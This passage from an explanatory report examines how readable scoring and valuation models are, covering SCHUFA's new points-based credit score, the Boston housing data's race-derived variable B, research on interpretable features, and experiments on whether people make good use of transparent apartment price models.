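| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 61 | Three years or less, or no loan | 61 |
| Property loan, or guarantee for one | 55 | Having one | 0 |
| Identity check | 38 | A check on record | 38 |
| Age of newest framework credit (a credit line to draw on as needed) | 36 | Over two years, or none | 36 |
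| Credit status | 19 | An instalment loan repaid as agreed | 9 |
| Total | 999 | | 818 |

Expatica, a website for people living abroad, puts the top rating class at 776 to 999 points, so the tenant is comfortably inside it.

Payment problems affect the score most. An unpaid bill counts only if the customer has not disputed it and has received at least two written reminders, among other conditions. While the bill remains unpaid, SCHUFA calculates no score and tells companies that a payment problem exists. Once the customer pays, they get 100 points for this criterion, then 135 after one year and 152 after two. SCHUFA deletes the entry after three years, which should restore the full 264. The lowest possible score is 100 because someone who has just settled a debt gets 100 points here even if they get none for anything else.

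Publishing the points also lets readers correct mistakes about them. Huertas's list of the twelve criteria includes the consumer's age and the number of telecommunications contracts. Neither is among the criteria SCHUFA describes, and according to Jäger, SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name do not enter the score.

### What one year or one contract changes

The tenant can use the table to see the effect of a decision before making it. Each row below starts from 818 points.

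| Event | Change in points | New total |
|---|---|---|
| A year passes and nothing else changes | +12 for time at address | 830 |
| First credit card | −24 for card age, −35 for a new contract | 759 |
| Move to another flat | −63 for time at address | 755 |
| Switch to a new bank and close the old account | −69 for bank contract, −35 for a new contract | 714 |
| A bill goes unpaid, is reported, and has just been settled | −164 for payment problems | 654 |

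The new credit card lowers the tenant's score in two ways. SCHUFA gives 24 points to people without a card, because they pose no credit card risk, and none to people who have had their first card for less than six months. The new contract also counts as one of the year's dealings with banks, which lowers the points for that criterion from 117 to 82. Together these changes take the tenant out of the top class. Just over a year later, the contract no longer counts and the card earns 23 points, so the tenant has one point less than if they had never applied. The card clearly raises the score only later, earning 59 points after five years and 81 after fifteen.

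Under these rules, switching banks to save on fees would lower this tenant's score by 104 points, because SCHUFA deletes a trouble-free account as soon as the bank reports that the customer has closed it. The tenant's oldest bank contract would then be the new one, which earns no points for three months. The drop is nearly as large as the 112 points that someone loses for a debt they settled two years ago. According to vzbv, the consumer federation, SCHUFA says it is working on solutions for customers who switch.

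A first instalment loan affects even more rows. With a seven-year car loan, the tenant would lose all 61 points for remaining term and the nine for credit status, plus some of the 66 for new loans. Repaying the loan in full would eventually earn 19 points for credit status, ten more than never having borrowed. An applicant who looks up only the "credit status" row would seriously underestimate how much the loan lowers their score.

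The score mostly changes in jumps. After fifteen years at the same address, the tenant gets no more points for it until the twentieth year. The jumps also let people work out for themselves how to raise their score. If the tenant moves and drops to 755, they can return to the top class by waiting until one of the two shop enquiries is more than a year old. They would then have 99 points instead of 71 for that criterion, and a total of 783.

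### Why these points

The table shows that the tenant loses 63 points by moving, but not why the figure is 63 rather than 20. SCHUFA says that people who have lived at an address for only a short time are more likely to get into payment difficulties, and it gives similar statistical reasons for other criteria. These reasons explain the direction of each effect but not its size. To check the size, a reader would need to know how often people in each band defaulted, and whether the difference remained once the model took account of their other features.

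A property loan earns 55 points because a bank has already examined the borrower's finances in detail and because people with such loans usually have stable finances. SCHUFA is therefore partly rewarding another lender's approval. Someone with equally stable finances who prefers to rent gets none of these points, but it would be foolish to buy a flat just to raise the score. In SCHUFA's data, moving is a sign of higher risk and taking out a mortgage is a sign of lower risk, but the points do not imply that either one causes people to pay late or on time.

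It is also unclear what chance of default a score of 818 represents. The old scores were percentages, and SCHUFA says it dropped them to make the score easier to understand. Huertas warns that an old score of 98.5% does not convert to 985 points. Modellers often scale a scorecard so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment, but the table does not include that number. If it were 40, the 63 points the tenant lost after moving would mean that their odds of default had tripled. If it were 100, the odds would have risen by about half. Lenders need some such conversion to set their thresholds, and they can work one out from their own customers' repayments, but the tenant can't.

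Customers used to get a figure that expressed a risk, but they couldn't see how SCHUFA had calculated it. Now they can follow the arithmetic but have less idea what the result means. The change helps people who want to check a calculation or plan ahead. It is less helpful to someone who wants to argue that a phone company was wrong to refuse them, because they can't tell whether their score implies a risk of one per cent or ten per cent.

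If a debt collection company asks SCHUFA about someone, that person's score falls for twelve months. SCHUFA's explanation of payment problems doesn't include the size of the drop, so a person in this position can't reproduce their score from the published steps.

### What the simpler model may have cost

According to Huertas, SCHUFA says that the new score still predicts well and that tests by its business customers confirm this. That is plausible, since a few features are sometimes enough to predict well, as the Lending Club comparison showed. But the claim is hard to assess without accuracy figures for the old and new scores on the same people. Huertas advises lenders to check whether they need additional data or models of their own, which suggests that the new score may be somewhat less accurate.

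SCHUFA's published figures show that 83% of consumers stayed in the same rating class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, most often from "excellent" to "good". These figures measure how closely the new score agrees with the old one, so they can't show which is more accurate. If the people who moved down default more often than those who moved up, the new score is an improvement. SCHUFA could test this with the historical payment records it keeps for trials of the new score. Stegmüller reports in *SCHUFA* that these records are missing from the copy of their data that consumers can request.

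Lenders also use the score in ways that a table for consumers doesn't cover. A bank that sets interest rates by risk needs to distinguish between people with clean records. The largest criterion doesn't help, because they all get 264 points for it. Their scores differ only on the other eleven criteria, several of which measure how settled a person is.

### Which criteria a person can influence

SCHUFA advises people to pay their bills on time, take out one large loan instead of several small ones, and choose accounts and cards they can keep for years. It also recommends comparing offers within a short period, because several enquiries within 28 days count as one. This is sound advice for gaining points, although the fees for keeping an expensive account for twenty years may outweigh the benefit of the extra points.

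Three criteria reward only the passing of time: the age of a person's oldest bank contract, the age of their oldest card and how long they have lived at their current address. Together they are worth up to 244 points, almost a quarter of the total. A person can avoid losing these points but can't earn them any faster.

Enquiries are worth up to 216 points, which agrees with SCHUFA's statement that their weight is now around 20%, down from 40% in the old score for banks. Customers don't fully control these enquiries, because when someone buys online and asks to pay later, the shop decides whether to check their record. SCHUFA says this can depend on whether the customer is new, how large the order is, or whether they are ordering unusually often. Four such checks in a year, at least 28 days apart, leave the customer with none of the 99 points available for such checks, even if they pay every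 bill immediately.

Changes can also be slow to appear, because SCHUFA updates scores only at the start of each quarter.

### The complaints that consumer centres collected

In June 2026 vzbv published an evaluation of complaints about the new score. Its staff read case descriptions that advisers at Germany's consumer centres had written between March and May, and sorted them by problem. Many complainants' ratings had fallen when SCHUFA changed its method, although their finances and behaviour had not changed. One person reported that SCHUFA had raised their rating under the old system and that it had dropped sharply a day later under the new one. Other people's ratings fell from "excellent" to "acceptable".

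vzbv states that the evaluation can't show how common such problems are, because the advisers picked out particularly striking cases. People who were content with their new score also had no reason to visit a consumer centre. The only figure for frequency comes from SCHUFA itself, which says 8% of people moved down a class. If that applies to all 68 million people in its records, more than five million had the kind of drop described in the complaints, but this doesn't show that their new ratings are wrong.

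One man had more than €300,000 in accessible savings, no debts and a score of 695, which is 304 points below the maximum. His savings could not raise his score because savings are not among the twelve criteria. His lack of debts can explain only part of the gap. Someone who has never had a credit card, an instalment loan or a property loan loses 57, 10 and 55 points respectively, and can still reach 877. At least 182 of the man's missing points must therefore have come from other criteria, such as a recent move or several enquiries.

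He could have found the rest by going through the table row by row, but that would not have told him why his rating had fallen. To explain a fall, SCHUFA would have to compare the new calculation with the old one, which is still secret. A customer may have lost points because enquiries now count for less and time at an address counts for more, or for some other reason. This helps explain how people could find a fully readable score incomprehensible, since they were asking how two models differed and could see only one.

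SCHUFA's replies did not help much in the cases vzbv describes. People who asked specific questions got general explanations of the method, and one who wrote in early April had received no answer by early May. Another found that SCHUFA had the wrong date for their move, and up to 94 points depend on that date. SCHUFA would correct it only if they sent an official certificate of residence, which they would have to pay for.

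Other complaints were about the criteria themselves. One person in Hesse asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?" Others objected to losing points for changing to a cheaper provider, or for never having wanted a credit card. These people understood the calculation well enough but wanted a justification for it, and a sentence about statistics did not satisfy them.

A 22-year-old complained, with some justification, that the score treated the normal circumstances of his age as risks. Suppose a 22-year-old opened an account with an overdraft and got a credit card at 18, has never borrowed otherwise, and has just moved for a job. Even with no payment problems and no enquiries, they can have at most 772 points, which is too few for the top class. The ages of contracts are a proxy for the customer's own age. SCHUFA replies, in Jäger's guide, that two thirds of people aged 18 to 25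 are rated "good" or "excellent" and that young people's scores can improve quickly. Comparing how often young and older people with 772 points default would settle the matter. If the young people default less often, the score is too hard on them.

### Who uses the new score, and the scores that consumers don't see

Only some companies so far see the same score as consumers, although SCHUFA presents the shared score as a major advantage. SCHUFA says about 25% of the business customers that used its industry scores have switched, but only eight of the 100 largest have. It expects about 50% of all customers and 25 of the largest 100 to use the new score by the end of 2026. The largest customers presumably request the most scores, so fewer than a quarter of decisions may have involved the new one. Banks generally need their supervisor's approval before they switch, and SCHUFA has given companies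 until the end of 2028 to do so.

In the meantime, the tenant with 818 points may apply to a bank that still uses an old SCHUFA industry score. Christine Steffen of the consumer centre in North Rhine-Westphalia criticises this in Jäger's guide, because consumers can't tell which score a company will use or how SCHUFA calculated it. The tenant could delay getting a credit card to protect a score the bank doesn't use.

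On 30 September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the problem would not end with the transition, because SCHUFA has further scoring models alongside the new one. Hesse's summary says that some of these are more complex and that they include a separate score for mortgages. n-tv's *Bericht* (2026) calls them "invisible" scores. Companies can get the additional credit data on request, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Schufa verteidigt neuen Score gegen Kritik an Intransparenz* (2026). The trade publication IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026) accused SCHUFA of trampling on the little trust it had begun to grow.

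SCHUFA rejected the charge that it was less transparent than it claimed. Its published statements do not rule out other scores. It promised that the new score would replace six named industry scores, and a mortgage score is not one of them. A separate mortgage score is also reasonable, since a mortgage is far larger than a phone bill, lasts for decades and is secured by a house. But SCHUFA also tells consumers that the new score lets them talk to their bank adviser "on an equal footing", because both see the same number. Mortgage applicants would be wrong to rely on that if the adviser also has a second score.

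Germany now requires SCHUFA to disclose what influences its score most (Schaaf 2026, *Schufa*), and this duty may make some of these scores public. In June, vzbv had already asked whether the new German rules would reliably cover every external credit score, a question that matters more now that several are known to exist. An applicant refused because of a mortgage score could also invoke the GDPR, but would first have to find out that the score existed.

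## The Boston housing data: why an explanation depends on what the features mean

SCHUFA's customers understood what "time at current address" meant, even when they objected to it. But an equally simple calculation can still make no sense to readers who can't tell what the model's features mean. The best-known example comes from a set of Boston house values that students and researchers have used for decades to practise fitting models.

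### A study of clean air

In *Hedonic Housing Prices and the Demand for Clean Air*, Harrison and Rubinfeld (1978) estimated what people would pay for cleaner air. Nobody sells clean air separately, so they inferred its value from house prices. For 506 census tracts in greater Boston in 1970, they related the median value of owner-occupied homes to nitrogen oxide pollution and twelve other features, such as the number of rooms, the crime rate and the distance to jobs. Their equation is an additive model of the logarithm of value. With everything else at its average, an increase of one part per hundred million in nitrogen oxides lowered the median value by $1,613.

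They needed the other features because polluted areas differ from clean ones in many ways. By their basic estimate, federal car emission controls were worth $83 a year to the average household. The figure fell to $47 when they left out two measures of access to jobs and highways, and rose to $105 when they left out the share of "lower status" residents. Therefore, a feature can be useful in a study like this even if people would not want it in a valuation of their own home.

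Other people then used the data for a different purpose, mostly to test how accurately a method predicted prices. They could do this without asking where the features came from. The University of Toronto's *The Boston Housing Dataset* sets two tasks, predicting the pollution level and the median home value. The data also came with popular free software, including scikit-learn, a Python machine-learning library.

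### A feature that cannot be decoded

One of the features is

B = 1000(Bk − 0.63)²,

where Bk is the Black share of a town's residents.

| Black share | B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 396.9 |
| 26% | 136.9 |
| 53% | 10 |
| 63% | 0 |
| 73% | 10 |
| 100% | 136.9 |

For a share of 0.53 the bracket is −0.10, and for 0.73 it is +0.10. Squaring removes the sign, so both towns get 10, and a reader can't tell which share produced it. Every other value up to 136.9, except zero, also fits two shares. Higher values each fit only one share, always below 26%, so the feature is unambiguous for towns with few Black residents.

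M Carlisle, whose analysis later helped persuade developers to drop the data, tried to recover the original shares from census records. Carlisle could not match all the values of B to the census, according to *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, an article from the fairness software project Fairlearn.

Harrison and Rubinfeld chose the formula because they expected house values to fall and then rise as the Black share of the population increased. They expected values to fall at first if white people regarded Black people as "undesirable neighbors", and to rise again at very high shares because of discrimination in the housing market. Studies of other US cities from that period found that Black households often paid more for similar housing, which gives the second expectation some support. The scikit-learn page on the data, *sklearn.datasets.load_boston*, describes them as assuming that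 "racial self-segregation" raised prices. This leaves out the prejudice and discrimination in the original account.

The fitted coefficient of (Bk − 0.63)² was 0.36. Going from no Black residents to 63% therefore lowers the predicted value by about 13%, and going from 63% to 100% raises it by about 5%. This looks like a finding, but the formula determines much of it. Multiplied out, the squared term is

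Bk² − 1.26Bk + 0.397.

The data could determine only the strength of the whole pattern, since its turning point was fixed at 63%. Fairlearn notes that Harrison and Rubinfeld gave no basis for that figure. A researcher could test it by fitting separate coefficients for Bk² and Bk and checking where the turning point falls, but this requires the original shares, and the published data contain only B.

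### Readable rules, wrong conclusions

B is easy to misread, and *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression* (2025) does so. The paper presents a method for finding discriminatory patterns in data and expressing them as if-then rules. On the Boston data, one statistically significant rule was "If B is high then MEDV is very low", where MEDV is the median home value. The paper takes a high B to mean a high proportion of Black residents and concludes that the rule reveals racial discrimination. But by the formula, a high B means a low Black share. The data may well contain evidence of discrimination, but this rule describes towns where fewer than 26% of residents were Black.

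A documentation error can have the same effect on a feature with an ordinary name. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (Longjohn, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes the German Credit data, which researchers have widely used since 1994 to test credit models. The documentation mixed up or misdescribed the codes of eight features. For housing, it listed code 2 as owning a home, when 2 means renting. Groemping traced the original papers and published a corrected version in 2019.

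This mistake does not change any prediction, because a model uses the number 2 the same way whatever it stands for. Neither accuracy measures nor tests of whether an explanation is faithful to the model can therefore detect it. Even if a Shapley value correctly measured how much code 2 contributed to a refusal, the letter would still tell a tenant that owning their home had counted against them.

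### How the data left scikit-learn

Reina (2017) asked scikit-learn's developers on their mailing list to replace the data because of the variable B. One reply was "No the Boston data will not go", because it is wrong to pretend that social problems don't exist. In another reply, a participant argued that people need data on ethnicity to check automated decisions for bias, but conceded that the dataset's creators were arguably not doing this.

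By October 2020 the developers had stopped using the data in their own examples and tests, according to *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, a later message on the same list. They marked the loading function as obsolete in version 1.0 and removed it in version 1.2. In their warning, they call B a "non-invertible variable" and recommend data from California or from Ames, Iowa, instead. Fairlearn keeps the Boston data as a teaching example and shows a warning by default.

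The argument about checking for bias is sound, but it supports recording the plain Black share, which an auditor could use, rather than B. Researchers who still use the data often delete B. *The Morgan-Pitman Test of Equality of Variances* (2025) drops it as controversial, and *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) drops it because of its formula. Deleting B removes the unreadable feature but leaves some information about race in the data. In Harrison and Rubinfeld's table of correlations, the Black share has a correlation of 0.43 with highway access, 0.41 with the tax rate, 0.36 with crime and 0.31 with the share of "lower status" residents. These correlations are moderate, but a model can combine the features.

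### What makes a feature interpretable

Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Need for Interpretable Features* that models are only as interpretable as their features. They had worked with social workers who decide which reports of possible child abuse to investigate. A linear model with more than 400 features gave each case a risk score from 1 to 20, and the researchers added explanations of what had raised or lowered the score. Most of the confusion and distrust came from the features rather than the type of model or explanation. For example, one expert saw that two parents' missing dates of birth had significantly lowered a child's risk score, and could not understand why missing dates would make a child safer.

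In 106 papers that mentioned interpretable features, they found only 30 with even a brief definition or measure. They therefore proposed a list of separate properties, including these:

| Property | Meaning | A feature without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Uses words or codes the reader knows | x12 |
| Human-worded | Uses the reader's natural phrasing | "The child has siblings: FALSE" |
| Understandable | Refers to something real that the reader can reason about | The logarithm of humidity |
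| Meaningful | The reader has grounds to think it is related to the outcome | Parents' missing dates of birth |
| Trackable | The reader can trace it to the raw data | An average silently filled in for a missing value |
| Simulatable | The reader can recompute it from the raw data | "Test grade over time", with no formula |

Two further properties matter mainly to developers. A feature is predictive if it correlates with the outcome, and model-ready if it has the exact form developers use in training. The feature x12 can have both of these properties and none of the others.

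Card utilisation has almost every property in the table. Applicants can calculate it by dividing their balance by their limit, if they know which day's balance the lender used. The default rate of an applicant's college, which Earnest allegedly used, is also readable and understandable. But applicants may not find it meaningful if they see no reason why other students' defaults should predict their own behaviour.

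Location is harder to present. Most people can read "latitude 42.36" but can't reason about it, and it is of little use without the longitude. A neighbourhood code such as "B4" is clear only to someone who has the map, such as a local valuer. A feature learned from photographs is even harder to understand. A neural network can turn a picture of a kitchen into several hundred numbers, and one of them may predict prices well without anyone knowing whether it reflects the worktops or the lighting. The same applies to numbers that a language model produces from the text of a listing. An owner could not check or challenge such a number.

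B is neither readable nor understandable, and Carlisle's attempt suggests that it is not fully trackable. Replacing B with the share of residents who are Black would solve all three problems, but the model would then openly price homes by their neighbours' race. Zytek and colleagues deliberately leave out properties that depend on what a feature is about, such as whether a person can change it, so someone has to judge separately whether a feature is acceptable.

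### Remedies and what they cost

Developers often make features less readable for good reasons. Many programs accept only numbers, and some predict better when all the features are on the same scale. If flats average 90 square metres with a standard deviation of 30, an area of 70 square metres becomes −0.67. Restricting a model to features that people find meaningful can also reduce its accuracy, because it may miss real patterns that nobody expected. Zytek and colleagues describe several remedies and their risks but don't measure the drawbacks.

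The easiest remedy is to translate features back for display. Turning −0.67 back into 70 square metres loses nothing, because each value corresponds to exactly one area. Translation is less exact when it merges features. Geerts and colleagues converted coordinates into street addresses for language models, which handle raw coordinates poorly. To compare explanations, they also added the Shapley values of each home's two coordinates to get one figure for location. This sum can differ from the Shapley value that location would get as a single feature. Suppose latitude, longitude and floor area together add 30,000 to a price, but only if all three differ from the baseline. Each gets 10,000, so location gets 20,000. If the program treats location as one feature from the start, it splits the 30,000 two ways and location gets 15,000.

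Binning replaces exact values with ranges. Zytek and colleagues prefer ranges with a real-world meaning, such as "infant" and "toddler", to ranges of equal width. Either way, differences within a range disappear. At 3,000 per square metre, flats of 61 and 89 square metres differ in price by 84,000, but a model with a single band from 60 to 90 would treat them alike. How much accuracy is lost depends on the number and position of the cut-points. The Lending Club scorecard with one cut-point per feature lost most of its accuracy, while Duke's model on the FICO data, which used more carefully chosen cut-points, lost none that the researchers could detect.

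Grouping similar homes can even improve accuracy. In *Unveiling Location-Specific Price Drivers*, Gümmer, Rosenberger and colleagues (2025) used 43,309 listings of German houses. They converted postcodes into coordinates because neighbouring postcodes don't always have neighbouring numbers. They divided the homes into two groups, mainly by location, then split each into eight smaller groups using more features. They fitted a separate readable model to each group, either a linear regression or an explainable boosting machine, the additive model made of curves. The table gives the average error in euros.

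| Grouping | Linear regression | Explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 170,745 | 110,387 |
| Two location groups | 127,272 | 87,276 |
| Sixteen groups | 107,996 | 80,925 |

Using sixteen groups reduced the error by 37% for linear regression and 27% for the boosting machine. Gümmer and colleagues report improvements of 58% and 36% because they divide the reduction by the new error instead of the old one. With sixteen groups, linear regression was slightly more accurate than a single boosting machine for the whole country. Gümmer and colleagues also used prices to form the first two groups. If a test home's own price helped to assign it to a group, the model had information that a valuer would lack, and part of the improvement is not real.

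Grouping makes more work for the reader. A validator has sixteen models to check. An owner needs only the model for their own group, but may also want to know why a similar house across the road is in another group. Gümmer and colleagues limited the number of groups partly for this reason.

Official neighbourhoods avoid some of these difficulties, because the boundaries exist before anyone fits a model. *Explainable AI for Urban Real-Estate Prediction* (2026) used eleven zones drawn by the Italian revenue agency, instead of coordinates, to model 1,153 flats for sale in Cagliari. With these features, a black-box neural network predicted asking prices per square metre only slightly better than linear regression did. The study did not test the same models with coordinates, so it doesn't show how using zones affected accuracy.

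The Cagliari researchers also kept gaps in the listings as a category called "Unspecified", since sellers may have reasons for omitting a detail. Some models gave this category noticeable weight. The label shows that a detail is missing, which a filled-in average would hide. But an owner who is told that "renovation status: unspecified" lowered their valuation learns only about the advertisement, not the flat. They could at least supply the missing detail and ask for a new valuation.

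The last remedy is to combine several features into one named concept. Zytek and colleagues add up three measures of sunlight at different times of day and call the result "light level", which is quicker to grasp than the three numbers. But they warn that a developer could put race into a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", and nobody would then see its separate effect.

The Boston data also contain a named concept, "lower status", which is the average of the share of adults without some high school education and the share of male workers classed as labourers. Fairlearn objects that this reflects a social judgement about class and not an objective fact. An area could also get the same figure by having many labourers or many people who left school early, and the two might affect prices differently. A validator would need the two original shares to investigate this, but the published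 data do not include them.

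## New York apartments: experiments on whether people can use a transparent price model

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when they can see its formula. They ran four experiments with 3,800 participants. A short formula based on bathrooms and floor area is about as readable as a valuation model can be, because its inputs are familiar, but people may not use the model better when they can see the formula.

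### The design

Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment: bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. Most participants also had help from a linear model. Its simpler version was

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

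One group saw this formula worked out for each apartment, and another saw only its result. Two more groups had a model that used all eight features, with the calculation shown to one group and hidden from the other. The hidden models were black boxes only because the researchers concealed a simple calculation. A fifth group had no model.

The two versions had the same coefficients for bathrooms and floor area, and each explained 82% of the variation in prices. With one exception, the researchers chose apartments for which both versions predicted the same price to the nearest $100,000. Everyone with a model therefore saw nearly the same predictions, and only the presentation differed.

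The first experiment had 1,250 US participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, with about 250 in each group. They practised on ten apartments and learned the real prices, then went through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, participants with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

Participants guessed what the model would predict, and the gap between that guess and the actual prediction measured how well they could predict its output. They also estimated each apartment's price themselves, and a smaller gap between this estimate and the model's prediction meant that they had followed the model more closely. Following it closely was usually sensible for the ten ordinary apartments. The last two had odd layouts and the model's predictions for them were far too high, so a large gap between a participant's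 estimate and the prediction meant that the participant had noticed something wrong.

One of these two apartments was real and had one bedroom and two bathrooms. It had sold for $649,000, but the two-feature model valued it at $1.19 million. This apartment was the exception, as the eight-feature model valued it about $90,000 lower. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000. With one bathroom the price would be $816,000, so the model adds $700,000 for two more bathrooms in the same space.

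### Better predictions of the model, but not better use of it

In the version published in 2021, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues give the average gaps for the ten ordinary apartments in dollars.

| Group | Guess at the model's output, gap from the real output | Own estimate, gap from the model's | Own estimate, gap from the sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, two features | 132,000 | 155,000 | 233,000 |
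| Open, eight features | 261,000 | 164,000 | 248,000 |
| Hidden, two features | 206,000 | 144,000 | 232,000 |
| Hidden, eight features | 239,000 | 151,000 | 234,000 |
| No model | – | – | 331,000 |

People who saw the transparent two-feature model were clearly the best at predicting its output, but those who saw the transparent eight-feature model were the worst, even behind people who saw no formula. Eight multiplications are hard to do in one's head, and the model also deducted money for each additional room, which participants may have taken for a mistake.

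Knowing the formula did not make people follow the model more closely. Estimates from people who saw the two-feature model's formula differed from the model's price by $155,000 on average, compared with $151,000 for people who used the eight-feature model with its formula hidden. Chance could easily explain that difference. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had copied the model's price, which was off by about $178,000 on average for these apartments. Still, people with any of the four versions did much better than people with no model.

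For the three-bathroom apartment, the groups' average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million. Participants with an open model stayed closer to the model's excessive price of $1.5 million than those with a hidden one, although the researchers had expected the opposite. The evidence is more mixed for the real two-bathroom apartment. The groups did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's price, but people with an open model made larger errors about the sale price than people with a hidden one, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

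The open groups' estimates also differed slightly more from the model's on ordinary apartments, by about $160,000 compared with $148,000 for the other groups. So the open groups trusted the model a little less where it was useful and more where it was badly wrong. The difference on ordinary apartments was small, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers repeated the experiment.

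### What the later experiments ruled out

Most Americans don't know what a Manhattan apartment costs, which might have made participants rely on the model. For the second experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided the prices by ten, to about the level of an ordinary US home, and recruited 750 new people. The main results were the same, and the open groups again did worse on the three-bathroom apartment.

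In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model, and revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|.

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and moves to $1 million has a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between the open two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. It also did not matter whether the researchers attributed the hidden model's predictions to a model or to a "human expert". But this time the groups shown an open model were as good as the others at correcting the price of the oddly laid out apartments.

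The researchers offered two possible explanations for this change. The first is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the earlier experiments, participants gave their final estimate with their guess at the model's output still on the screen. Those who knew the formula had guessed high, while those who didn't had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the strange layout. In the third experiment, everyone saw their own first estimate instead. The second explanation is that the coefficients and sums distracted people from noticing that the apartment had three bathrooms but only one bedroom.

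The fourth experiment, with 800 people and only the two-feature model, left out the step of guessing the model's output. The open group again stayed closer to the model's excessive prices, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants saw a red warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved their estimates, and among those who saw it, the open and hidden groups did not differ significantly. This held even for an apartment with three bathrooms in 350 square feet, which the model valued at $1.14 million.

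These results fit the attention explanation but don't prove it, because the researchers did not record what people looked at or how they reasoned. "Information overload" is also an odd term for a formula with two features. The formula may instead have given people a reason to believe the price. Someone who reads that each bathroom is worth $350,000 may feel that three bathrooms justify $1.5 million, and a warning about the layout would weaken that feeling too.

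Under either explanation, the researchers' advice is sensible. They suggest asking users for their own estimate before showing the model's, warning them about unusual cases, and perhaps hiding the calculation until users ask for it. The warning is the hardest to implement, because the researchers had picked the unusual apartments themselves, whereas a working valuation system would have to detect them.

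### Homeowners, valuers and validators

The participants had no stake in the prices and received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50. A homeowner examines one valuation, of a property they know well, and may lose money if it is wrong. They also know things about the property that the model leaves out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues mention the "broken leg problem" from research on decisions. Even if a model predicts very well how often someone goes to the cinema, people should ignore it in a week when that person has a broken leg. An apartment's owner is the person most likely to know of a similar reason to ignore the model's price, such as a bathroom that floods.

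The experiments also tested only one kind of mistake, in which the formula produced a bad estimate from correct facts about the apartment. Owners probably more often want to check whether the facts are right. The experiments provide no evidence on whether an open formula helps with that, but it should, because an owner with one bathroom who reads "3 × $350,000" can see both the error and how much it adds to the estimate.

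Professional valuers know that a third bathroom in a small apartment adds little, but they could also miss an odd layout because they work through many properties in a row, as the participants did. Technical training may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. The 2021 version cites a study in which data scientists put too much trust in two explanation tools, SHAP and InterpretML's additive models, and misused them.

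The open formula was valuable to the researchers themselves. They designed the odd apartments by reading the coefficients and noticing that the model added $350,000 for a bathroom in any apartment. They acknowledge that this would have been harder with a black box. A validator who studies a model before anyone uses it is in the same position, so the results are no argument against giving validators readable models, though they are a reason to doubt that a loan officer or valuer who sees the formula beside every case will catch what the validator missed.

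### How a valuer adjusts a comparable sale

Valuers usually explain a price by starting from a sale. The linear formula at the beginning gave a value of 260,000 for the invented flat of 70 square metres, ten minutes from the station. If a similar flat of 80 square metres at the same distance recently sold for 285,000, the valuer subtracts 30,000 for its ten extra square metres, at 3,000 each, and arrives at 255,000.

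The 5,000 difference has a simple source. The formula would have valued the larger flat at 290,000, which is 5,000 more than it sold for. If the adjustments come from the same formula, then

adjusted price = formula's price for this flat + (comparable's sale price − formula's price for the comparable),

or 260,000 + (285,000 − 290,000) = 255,000. The adjusted comparable therefore corrects the formula by the amount of its error on a similar property. This is an improvement if the error reflects something both flats share, such as a noisy street. It makes the estimate worse if the seller was merely in a hurry.

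For this reason, valuers use several sales. Suppose another flat has 65 square metres, is fourteen minutes from the station, and sold for 250,000. Adding 15,000 because the flat being valued is larger and 4,000 because it is closer to the station gives 269,000. The average of the two adjusted prices is 262,000, though a valuer might give more weight to the more similar flat.

An owner can object to each step, for instance because the larger flat had a new kitchen, and some tax offices send owners a list of comparables. The figure of 3,000 per square metre is harder to challenge. In *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), one valuation professional said that firms follow no strict rules for adjustments, and another said of the rules, "we only use them, not derive them".

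### Comparables XAI: adjusting one step at a time

Zhang and colleagues, at the National University of Singapore, use a black-box model to supply the adjustments. Constant rates work badly when the model's prices don't change linearly with features such as floor area. An extra ten square metres may add a lot to the price of a small flat and little to that of a large one, so a rate measured near the comparable can be wrong for the property being valued.

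The method draws a path from the comparable home to the property through a few hypothetical homes, with a separate set of rates for each step. A program adjusts the path to minimise the sum of four penalties and the difference between the path's prices and the model's. The penalties discourage changing many features from one home to the next, changing the same feature more than once, reversing direction, and making steps of very unequal size. Stronger penalties make the path easier to read but less faithful to the model.

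One illustration uses a house that sold for $600,000.

| Step | Change | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Living area | 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 |
| Condition | Grade 3 to 4 | +$2,800 |
| Distance to downtown | 2.39 to 2.34 miles | +$44,800 |

The adjusted price is $570,700. A second house sold for $710,000, or $662,300 after adjustment. Weighting the two adjusted prices by similarity gives an estimate of $620,200.

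The example also shows why someone should read the steps. The last step adds $44,800 for being 0.05 miles (about 80 metres) closer to downtown, which few owners would believe. The model prices the first comparable at $554,400 and the property at $504,600, so a perfectly faithful path would lower the price by $49,800. These three steps lower it by only about $29,300.

The display puts the model's prediction for each comparable house beside the actual sale price. The model was 7.6% too low for one house and 11.3% too low for the other, which suggests that its $504,600 prediction is also too low. In a preliminary study with 25 students, some participants reasoned this way and raised their estimates. When the errors went in both directions, participants found the information harder to use.

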